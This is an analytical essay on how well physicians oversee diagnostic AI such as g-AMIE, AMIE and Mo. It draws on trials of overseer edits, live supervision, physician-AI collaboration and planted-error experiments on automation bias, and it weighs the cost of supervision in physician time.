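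In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted each case into the system and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians wrote their own answers using ordinary references such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its analysis, and decided whether to change anything. The system could also show where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source.

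| Condition | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | not reported |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then physician | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not reported |

The physician-first group scored 75% on the answers it wrote before consulting the AI. The AI alone scored 90%, according to the paper's abstract, but this score comes from only 30 responses. It did not differ significantly from the score of either group using AI.

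Physicians clearly did better with AI, in either order, than without it. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, because Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. But the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, and that difference was statistically significant.

Judging first also took an average of 57 seconds, or 9%, longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians, all in the physician-first group, had not followed the instructions for every case. Excluding them increased the difference to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and made it significant.

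In this trial, the extra minute did not improve accuracy and may have reduced it. That result depends on the AI being good, because physicians who rely on an AI that is usually right will usually score higher. An independent opinion is most valuable when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test that. Even so, after physicians who had judged first read the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52, so writing down an answer does not always stop people from abandoning it when they shouldn't.

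The first answer is also useful as a record. Everett and colleagues could count those gains and losses only because the physicians had recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's. In the cockpit, an overseer who approves a diagnosis may have reached it independently or just read it on the screen, and the clinic cannot tell which.

The trial also found that the AI often failed to follow its instruction to analyze the case before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A physician could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation when the AI was partly repeating her own opinion. g-AMIE avoids the problem because it finishes its note before the overseer opens the case. The two opinions would be independent if the cockpit hid the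 Assessment, the Plan and the message until the overseer had read the transcript and entered a diagnosis.

If this lengthened each review by the 9% to 15% seen in the trial, a physician could cover about 1.5 times as many patients instead of 1.7. The increase might be larger in practice, because both groups in the trial had to write full answers, while an overseer in the cockpit starts from a finished draft. That seems too much time to add to every routine case for a benefit that the trial did not find. Doing it on a random tenth of cases would add only one or two percent to total review time. The clinic would learn how often its physicians and its AI disagree before either has influenced the other. Where the true diagnosis later becomes clear, it would also learn which of them was right.

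## Whether the physicians' edits improved the diagnoses

In the g-AMIE study, independent physicians graded each note before and after the overseer reviewed it. The overseers' edits usually didn't change the grade for g-AMIE's diagnoses, and when they did, they lowered it more often than they raised it.

### The quality of the drafts

Vedadi and colleagues used Gemini to compare the top diagnosis in each note with the condition the actor was playing. g-AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the 60 scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the PCPs and 63.3% for the NPs and PAs. g-AMIE also runs on Gemini, but matching a diagnosis to an answer key leaves little room for bias, and the physician raters also preferred g-AMIE's differential diagnoses.

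g-AMIE's score rises to 91.7% if the right diagnosis can appear anywhere on its list. That means the right diagnosis came first in 49 scenarios, came lower down in six and was missing from five. An overseer who doubted the top diagnosis could find the right one on the list in those six scenarios, but had to think of it herself in the five where it was missing.

The plans were much weaker than the diagnoses, so an overseer had far more to add to the plan. Gemini also counted how many of the recommended next steps each plan contained, and g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of them, compared with 32.9% for the PCPs and 34.1% for the NPs and PAs.

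Raters also scored composite quality, which is the quality of the final result after the physician edited the draft. They gave favorable ratings to 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, 35.0% of the PCPs' and 43.3% of the NPs' and PAs'. Overseers reviewed the cases of all three groups, so g-AMIE's higher score probably reflects better drafts more than better review. Measuring the effect of the review requires comparing grades from before and after editing.

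### What the edits changed

Edits improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in four of 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in 20, so chance is a possible but not very convincing explanation. Edits improved the diagnosis more often for the human groups, in 20% of the PCPs' scenarios and 16.7% of the NPs' and PAs'.

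Raters judged how appropriate each differential was on a five-point scale. A case counts as worse even if its rating only dropped from "very appropriate" to "appropriate", so the 13 worse cases are not 13 patients with a wrong diagnosis. An overseer could cause such a drop by deleting an unlikely condition that the answer key included.

The small number of improvements is also less damning because g-AMIE left less to improve. Its top diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios, while the PCPs' was wrong in 28 and the NPs' and PAs' in 22. The overseers improved four, 12 and ten notes respectively, equal to 36%, 43% and 45% of the number of wrong top diagnoses. The comparison is rough, since the improved notes need not be the ones with a wrong top diagnosis, but it suggests that the overseers were nearly as good at improving g-AMIE's work as the clinicians', though the 13 reductions are harder to explain.

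The overseers sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but the raters agreed with only half of their decisions on g-AMIE's cases and at most 40% of those on the clinicians' cases. In 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the raters thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately, either because it needed more edits or because the overseer should have left it alone. In the remaining 6.7% of g-AMIE's cases, they thought the overseer should have asked for another consultation. The raters objected to unnecessary edits more often for g-AMIE than for the clinicians.

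The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's recommendations for follow-up appointments, which had been less suitable than those of the NPs and PAs. The edits generally worsened its choice of tests, one of its strengths. A clinic might therefore do better by asking overseers to focus on follow-up and change the tests only for a definite reason, though nobody has tried this with g-AMIE.

The review of the case of Amy Zhang, the simulated ulcer patient, was useful but incomplete. Her overseer added the emergency warning but did not name the acid-reducing drug, give its dose, or specify a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes many ulcers. The reviewed plans from both human groups included these details. Amy had also told g-AMIE that she took ibuprofen for headaches. The message advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but did not mention ibuprofen, which can cause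 ulcers and make them bleed.

### Possible explanations

Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the pattern could be a form of regression towards the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. g-AMIE's drafts started near the top of the scale, where a second rating has more room to fall than to rise, so regression probably explains some of the reductions. Researchers could find out how many by asking raters to grade the same unedited note twice and comparing the scores.

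However, the edits themselves can also make scores converge, apart from any statistical effect. If an overseer rewrites every draft to resemble what she would have written, she will improve the weak drafts and make some of the strong ones worse. The quality of the edited notes would then move towards her own level, which is the concern when the AI is the better diagnostician.

Lack of training is another possible explanation, and Vedadi and colleagues expect that familiarity with the cockpit would improve the combined result. That seems likely for avoidable mistakes, such as deleting a sensible alternative diagnosis to shorten the note. Training may help less when an overseer considers the case carefully, disagrees with g-AMIE and is wrong. The early-career PCPs who took histories in the study were often confident about notes that raters found incomplete. If the overseers were similar, some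 of them will have overruled g-AMIE too readily, but the study did not measure their confidence.

The grading may also have missed much of what the overseers did. Many edits removed a confabulation, added a safety warning or sent the patient to more urgent care. Amy's warning could have prevented a death, but it would not have changed the grade of her differential. The raters had a separate question about escalation, but Vedadi and colleagues say the value of such edits is hard to measure because clinicians disagree about them. This is a good reason to think the study understates the benefits of review, though it does not explain why the diagnoses got worse.

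Finally, the raters may have been wrong, or may have had a different clinic in mind than the overseers did. The overseers thought that about 40% of note sections needed a clinically significant edit, but the raters often saw no improvement afterwards. The study does not establish which group was right. Vedadi and colleagues note that the two groups may have judged the same edit by the needs of different settings, because the cockpit did not state the setting. They also cite earlier emergency-room research in which raters of clinical notes agreed far less once scribes began writing the notes.

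The raters' answers are also hard to reconcile. On the composite quality scale, a rating of "fair" or better required a correct decision by the overseer. Raters put 20% of g-AMIE's cases below "fair", which implies that at least 80% of the decisions were correct, but when asked directly they approved of 50%. Read literally, the two answers conflict in at least 18 of the 60 cases. The 43.3% therefore deserves less weight than the before-and-after comparison, which at least used the same question for both versions of a note.

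### When review lowers the error rate

A little arithmetic shows why a good draft is hard to improve. It is an illustration and not a finding of any of these studies. Suppose that the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The overseer corrects each wrong draft with probability *d* and spoils each correct one with probability *f*. After review, the remaining errors are those she failed to correct plus those she introduced:

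error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review lowers it only if the errors the physician corrects, *e* × *d*, exceed the errors she creates, (1 − *e*) × *f*. The table assumes that she catches half of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Share of correct drafts she can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|
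| 20% | 100 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 5% | 25 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 10 | 1.0% |

An overseer can spoil one correct draft in nine or ten and still be useful if the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, but only about one in a hundred if it is wrong in 2%. Her skill at finding errors is the same in every row, and only the number of correct drafts she reviews changes.

The table probably overstates how well an overseer would do with a very good AI, because it keeps *d* at 50%. As an AI improves, its remaining errors are likely to be the difficult ones, which she is less likely to catch. She can reduce *f* by trusting the AI more and changing less, but then she will also let more errors through. An overseer who approves everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so she does no harm, but the clinic pays for her time and gets no corrections.

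Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Including severity can change whether the edits count as an improvement. If an AI is wrong in 2% of 1,000 cases, a physician who corrects half of the 20 errors and introduces errors into 2% of the correct drafts removes ten errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30. But if the errors she removed were missed emergencies, with ten units of harm each, and the errors she added were unnecessary blood tests, with one unit each, she removed 100 units of harm and added about 20.

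An overseer can correct more errors than she creates and still do net harm. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of 1,000 cases, and she corrects half of those errors but spoils 5% of the correct drafts. She then corrects 100 errors and creates 40. If the corrected errors were trivial and each new one, such as a deleted referral, did five times as much harm, she would have removed 100 units of harm and added 200.

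The best argument for keeping a reviewer whose edits lower the average score is that the reviewer may catch dangerous errors. A clinic that relies on this argument should be able to show that its physicians do catch them, and the g-AMIE results do not settle this. The overseers often added escalations, but raters still found plans that lacked a needed one.

### Physicians with AI against AI alone

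Other researchers had found similar results before g-AMIE, mostly in studies where the physician does the work and the AI advises. The best known is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

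Goh and colleagues proposed that the physicians had written poor prompts, had stuck to their first ideas, or had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The comparison of GPT-4 alone with physicians using conventional references was also a secondary analysis, and its margin of error was wide, putting GPT-4's lead anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

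A later trial by the same group, with 92 physicians making treatment decisions, had more encouraging results. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They still did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its overview of these trials.

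Radiologists had a similar problem with a specialized AI in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, as summarized by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The AI outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not materially improve their diagnoses. They tended to treat the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same case. They moved towards the AI's view when it gave a confident prediction but not when it gave an uncertain one, and they took longer than radiologists working without it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that either the AI or the radiologist should decide a case alone.

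The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite to show that people tend to worsen the performance of an AI that is better than they are. At least 20 of its 106 experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than the people alone. The Medical Economics article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

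All of this work is from 2025 or earlier, and the poor results could have been due to clumsy chatbots and inexperienced users. Everett and colleagues say in the preprint of their trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), that Goh's result motivated them to design their system for collaboration. That system closed most of the gap between the physicians and the AI alone.

The newest trial, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and shows the passages it relied on. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing CORA's answers and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

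| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Everett, 2026 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% | Everett and colleagues |
| Chanda, 2026 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | Chanda and colleagues; last figure calculated from their counts |

The result in the last row is much better than physicians achieved alone, but worse than CORA achieved alone. The published counts can be put into the formula. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 answers, so *e* is 12.5%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases, so *d* is about 34%. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so *f* is about 10%. For the physicians to break even, *f* would have had to be below 5%. Treated as a review of CORA's work, their involvement raised the error rate from 12.5%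 to 17.4%.

This is a little unfair to the physicians, who started from their own answers and kept them by default. An overseer in the cockpit starts from the AI's draft and keeps its answer unless she edits the text. Starting from the AI's answer would probably have lowered *f*, and *d* along with it.

The sources CORA displayed had a mixed effect. Some physicians began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from CORA. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the cited passages supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally. Citations are supposed to make an AI's answer easier to check, but here they may have made its errors more persuasive.

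How an AI presents its advice seems to matter more generally. In a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice greatly affected accuracy, and a list of possible diagnoses produced no significant gain over no AI. g-AMIE's Assessment is a list of this kind with reasons attached.

Physicians can also make the AI worse. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 configurations of eight models a simulated clinician's written opinion on 61 difficult cases. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had graded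 as potentially fatal, against 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, every model improved, though partly by copying it. When a physician and an AI discuss a case, the AI's error rate *e* therefore varies with the physician, whereas it is fixed in g-AMIE's workflow.

### The argument for removing the physician

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it is likely to make care worse, according to Medical Economics. They also argued that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work by 2030. They give two reasons why physicians' corrections might do harm. People, especially experts, often override an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate,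 which raises *f*. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose skills, which would lower *d* over time.

Two of the authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay is fairly open about its weak points, though. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, and in a few recent studies physicians still matched or beat the AI, for example on cases with unusual features.

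The replies have been less specific. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Many people would not, but that isn't evidence of whether a physician's edits improve the AI's advice. Sumant Ranji urges caution in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026), citing medicine's long experience with quality improvement. This is a stronger objection, because higher scores on written cases don't necessarily mean healthier patients.

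The evidence is also limited in a more basic way, because the physicians had no information that the AI lacked. In the trials by Goh, Everett and Chanda, both worked from the same written case, and g-AMIE's overseers had only the transcript and the draft. The physicians could improve on the AI only through better judgment, and the AI already had the advantage there. A physician who could telephone Amy Zhang to ask about her stools, or take her pulse, would know things that the AI did not. She could then correct errors that rereading would not reveal, without becoming more likely to spoil a correct draft.

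## Physicians watching AMIE live with real patients

g-AMIE's overseers knew only what the cockpit showed them. Physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston could find out more when AMIE first talked to real patients, because one of them could speak to the patient during the chat and another saw the patient a few days later. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe how this worked with 100 patients between April and November 2025.

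The patients had booked an urgent care visit at the hospital's primary care practice and chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. This version of AMIE was allowed to give individualized medical advice. It took a history, asked the patient to correct its summary, and then presented possible diagnoses. If the patient asked, it also suggested next steps to discuss with the doctor. AMIE worded the diagnoses and suggestions tentatively and added disclaimers, but they would still count as advice under the g-AMIE study's definition. Patients saw AMIE's messages as soon as it wrote them, so the safeguard was a physician who could step in.

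### The supervisor's job

Seven internists, who specialize in adult medicine, served as supervisors, with one assigned to each chat. The patient joined a video call and shared their screen. Once the chat began, the supervisor turned off the camera and microphone and read along. The supervisor had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
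- the interaction with the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress
- the supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation
- the patient asked to stop

Only the second and third criteria directly concern AMIE's behavior. The third is the broadest, and Brodeur and colleagues deliberately left room for judgment in applying it.

When the chat ended, the supervisor stayed on the call for a debrief to answer questions and correct any errors AMIE had made. A patient might therefore believe something false for a few minutes rather than until the appointment.

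The supervisor's job was to prevent harm. The chat continued unless the supervisor interrupted it, and the supervisor did not approve or edit AMIE's list of diagnoses. The PCP who later saw the patient was responsible for the diagnosis. That PCP was never the supervisor, and was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, but the researchers withheld it from the patient and the PCP so they could later compare it with the PCP's plan.

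### No stops and three remarks

No supervisor stopped a chat. In three cases, the supervisor said something to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency and found that the patient wasn't having one. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the patient's surgery was in the future, when it had already happened.

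The surgery date is the only clear factual error of the three, and it was unlikely to mislead anyone because the patient presumably knew when the surgery was. The other two remarks both concerned emergencies, even though the clinic's triage staff had already excluded patients who needed emergency care. In the simulated ulcer case, Amy Zhang's warning to go to the hospital had to wait for the overseer's review, but in Boston the supervisor could ask the missing question or give the warning on the same call.

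As a partial check on the supervisors, three physicians who had not supervised a given chat rated it afterwards. Their median rating was never unfavorable for the accuracy of AMIE's explanations or for its care for the patient's welfare. The few unfavorable ratings concerned gaps in the history, such as past illnesses or medication. These ratings make it less likely that the supervisors watched anything obviously dangerous without stepping in, although some of the raters had supervised other chats in the study.

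### What zero stops in 100 chats can show

A count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that each chat has a probability *p* of needing a stop. The chance of seeing no stops in *n* chats is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to look for the highest *p* that would still produce no stops one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This shortcut, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit of about 3% for 100 chats. In a clinic with 2,000 chats a day, a rate of 3% would mean 60 stops a day. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, supervisors would have to watch 3,000 chats without stopping any.

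Those 3,000 chats would also all have to use the same system. Halfway through the Boston study, AMIE became slow, and the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but each model was used in only about 50 chats, so the limit for each model separately is 6%.

The rule also assumes that supervisors recognize every chat that needs stopping. If they recognize only a share *d* of them, the limit applies to *p* × *d*, where *p* is the share of chats that need stopping. If *d* is 50%, the upper limit on *p* doubles to about 6%. Brodeur and colleagues did not measure *d*.

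The rule also doesn't account for how patients were selected, and they were probably easier than a typical clinic's. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants needed a single main complaint, English as their primary language, and a computer, because the screen sharing did not work with phones. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. They also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online.

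Two patients who should have been excluded started a chat anyway, because the reason recorded for their visit didn't match the pregnancy or mental health issue they went on to raise. The researchers left both out of the 100. A clinic using AMIE routinely would have to deal with such patients, and with some who, unlike any in the study, need to go straight to an emergency room.

### AMIE's diagnoses and the PCPs' plans

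Of the 100 patients, 98 went to their appointment. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It ranked the diagnosis first in 55 (56%).

AMIE's first suggestion was therefore wrong for 43 patients, and the supervising physicians stopped none of those chats. The absence of stops is thus weak evidence that AMIE's diagnoses were accurate. Supervision didn't necessarily fail, though, because nobody could be sure of the right diagnosis during the chat, and a tentative list that ranks it third may do no harm.

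The 90% figure may also be slightly too high. In 52 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which rested on the judgment of the PCP or a specialist. Many of the PCPs had read AMIE's list by then, and if it influenced them, AMIE's accuracy was partly measured against its own suggestions. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not significant, and the cases without a test may have been easier.

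AMIE's confidence would not have helped a supervisor find its wrong answers. Brodeur and colleagues examined the probabilities that AMIE assigned to its diagnoses during each chat and found that it became more confident as the conversation went on, whether or not its first diagnosis was right. When it was wrong, its accuracy was about the same at the end of the chat as at the start.

A panel of physicians also rated AMIE's differentials and plans against those of the PCPs, without being told which was which. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the highest rating.

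| What the panel rated | AMIE | PCPs | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | No |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 64 | 74 | No |
| Safety of the plan | 86 | 87 | No |
| Practicality of the plan | 73 | 91 | Yes |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | 66 | 86 | Yes |

The PCPs could examine the patient and read the health record, and many also had AMIE's transcript, whereas AMIE had only the chat. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's summary of the study, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) describe the gap in the plans as expected for this reason. A physician who has felt the patient's abdomen may be able to skip a scan that AMIE would have to recommend. Some of this gap may close as AMIE gets access to more information. In a pilot with patient actors, reported in *Towards Expert-level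 Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE's automated score for perception and examination rose from 42.5% by text to 70.4% by video.

The PCPs' extra information did not clearly improve their differentials, which is a little surprising. The blinding may have hidden some of the difference. To disguise the source, the researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one, usually the PCP's, and had Gemini rewrite every plan as two short steps under each of three headings.

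Two of AMIE's plans received an unfavorable rating for safety, and none of the PCPs' plans did. Two plans are too few to conclude much from. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so the lack of stops is no evidence that those plans would have been safe to show them.

The PCPs did not always see AMIE's work either. They returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they did not have a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. One reason was that AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. For those 16 patients, the supervisor was the only physician who had checked AMIE's statements before the visit. In the other 44 surveys, PCPs found the material helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one.

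### Alan's chatbot Mo

A physician can also supervise a conversation without watching all of it. Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service in which members ask doctors medical questions. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot whose replies a doctor must rate within 15 minutes. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomized trial of Mo. Mo classified 640 of 1,566 conversations as out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress. The service offered Mo to 474 of the remaining 926 patients, chosen at random. Of those, 340 accepted and 298 completed a conversation.

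The 15 minutes start when Mo sends a message, so the patient can read it before a doctor does. The doctor gives the message one of four ratings, and the lowest hides it from the patient and requires the doctor to take over. When the conversation ends, the doctor reviews all of it and must write to the patient to confirm or add to Mo's advice.

That last step matters more than the 15-minute rule suggests, because a conversation could end before the doctor had to rate even the first message. Mo sent about four messages per conversation and typically replied within seconds, while patients took about a minute to answer. At that pace, a conversation could be over in five or six minutes.

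Doctors rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 as poor, and hid three. They judged 95% of the completed conversations good or excellent overall and none dangerous, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Lizée (2024) writes in *Is AI ready for patients?*, on Alan's website, that no conversation raised safety concerns, which is hard to reconcile with that flag.

Hiding a message, the closest equivalent to a stop in Boston, happened in at most three of 340 conversations, or just under 1%. If the stop rate in Boston were also 1%, the chance of no stops in 100 chats would be more than one in three, so the two results are compatible.

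Patients offered Mo were slightly more satisfied than the control group (an average of 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42) and found the information clearer. However, only a fifth of patients gave ratings, and those who used Mo also heard from a doctor at the end. The safety figures come from the doctors who supervised the conversations, and nobody graded the doctors' own conversations in the same way, so the trial can't show whether Mo's advice was better or worse than the doctors'.

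### The cost in physician time

Neither study reports how many minutes physicians spent on supervision, but the designs allow a rough comparison. In Boston, one physician attended the whole chat and the debrief, and another then saw the patient as usual. If a chat takes 20 minutes, the limit in Tu and colleagues' simulated consultations, and the setup and debrief add five minutes, a clinic with 2,000 chats a day would need about 104 physicians working eight-hour days to supervise them. Under the same assumptions, the clinic would need 50 physicians for g-AMIE's review after the conversation. If physicians held the conversations themselves, it would need 83, which is fewer than it would need to supervise AMIE live.

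Appointments might become shorter in return. PCPs said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more verifying what AMIE had collected. But the study had no comparison group, and some PCPs found it inefficient to read the transcript at a different time from their usual preparation. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that live supervision is resource-intensive and present it as a gold standard for safety. Live supervision is reasonable for a first study with real patients, but it could not relieve a shortage of doctors.

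Mo's doctors have less to do per patient. They can read a few short messages while handling other conversations, though someone always has to be available to meet the deadline. The larger limit on savings is how many conversations Mo can handle. If Alan offered Mo to every eligible patient and the same share completed a conversation, Mo would handle about 37% of all conversations. People would still have to handle the other 63%, even if supervision took no time.

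Google ran a larger study without live supervision, but it gave the AI a narrower job. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 866 chats in the Google Health app. The AI helped people prepare questions for their doctor and was not meant to diagnose them. Clinicians later reviewed 272 of the completed chats. Among the 189 that used Google's purpose-built preparation agent, about 12 had at least one step that the reviewer did not rate favorably for safety. This includes middling ratings, so those chats were not necessarily dangerous. The review came too late to correct anything for those patients, and it left out the 42% of chats that people abandoned.

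## Whether physicians notice mistakes planted in AI advice

No supervisor in Boston stopped a chat, but nobody knew how many needed stopping. Most research on physicians and AI also doesn't establish how many errors there were to catch. Researchers can measure how often a reviewer catches errors only if they know where the errors are, which is simplest when they plant the errors themselves.

### Why accuracy scores say little about vigilance

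Most trials include only the mistakes the AI makes on its own, and score the physicians' final answers. If the AI is good, very few of the cases test whether physicians notice its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with an AI's help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%, so catching all of those errors instead of none would raise the pathologists' overall accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The pathologists got 460 readings wrong, and the AI had been right in at least 340 of them, so their score mostly reflects how often they failed to follow good advice.

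The trial of the dermatology system CORA had a similar problem. Accuracy rose for 37 of the 46 physicians, but only 48 of the 736 answers involved a physician who was right and then received wrong advice. The physicians gave in to the wrong advice in 17 of those 48. Chanda and colleagues looked for this and reported it, but it isn't visible in the averages.

In a planted-error experiment, researchers take cases with known answers and alter the AI's advice in some of them. Each altered case tests the reviewer, so researchers can estimate *d*, the share of errors she corrects, much more directly. Planting errors in a fifth of 1,000 cases gives them 200 errors to study, compared with 20 if they relied on the natural errors of an AI that is wrong 2% of the time.

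Experiments with planted mistakes are artificial. Reviewers who meet a mistake every few cases may become suspicious, so these experiments could overstate how well they would catch the mistakes of a reliable system. People monitor automation less carefully when it rarely fails, according to a brief from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality. On the other hand, participants may not try as hard as they would with a real patient, because a mistake in an experiment harms nobody.

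Long before language models, researchers were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to aviation. *Black Box Warning*, an article about AI in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. When the computer wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and some patients got drugs they did not need.

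### A trial with physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, included 44 physicians registered in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The trial ran in the summer of 2025 and appeared in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

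Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose the same six written cases, and could use conventional diagnostic resources or consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Twenty-two physicians were offered the recommendations as GPT-4o had written them. For the other 22, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

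The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), gives the scoring plan. For each case, a physician named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose a top diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. A reasonable top diagnosis earned one point and the best one earned two. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

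| Measure | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If that group did as well as the first group on its three sound cases, it scored about 62% for the top diagnosis on the three flawed ones, 29 points lower than on the sound ones. Some of its members never looked at the AI's advice, so the drop was probably larger among those who did. A score of 62% would still mean that the physicians often reached the right diagnosis despite the error.

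The 29-point gap doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, because no group worked without AI. The first group got correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap is help that the second group didn't get. Other studies suggest that part of it is harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its starting level. The distinction matters more to a clinic deciding whether to use AI than to one that already relies on a reviewer to catch errors, since the wrong diagnosis gets through either way.

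The trial also can't show whether AI training or access to standard resources made a difference, because every physician in it had both. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reads it as showing that they made none, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial does show that a large effect remained after 20 hours of instruction.

### Whether the bias is specific to machines

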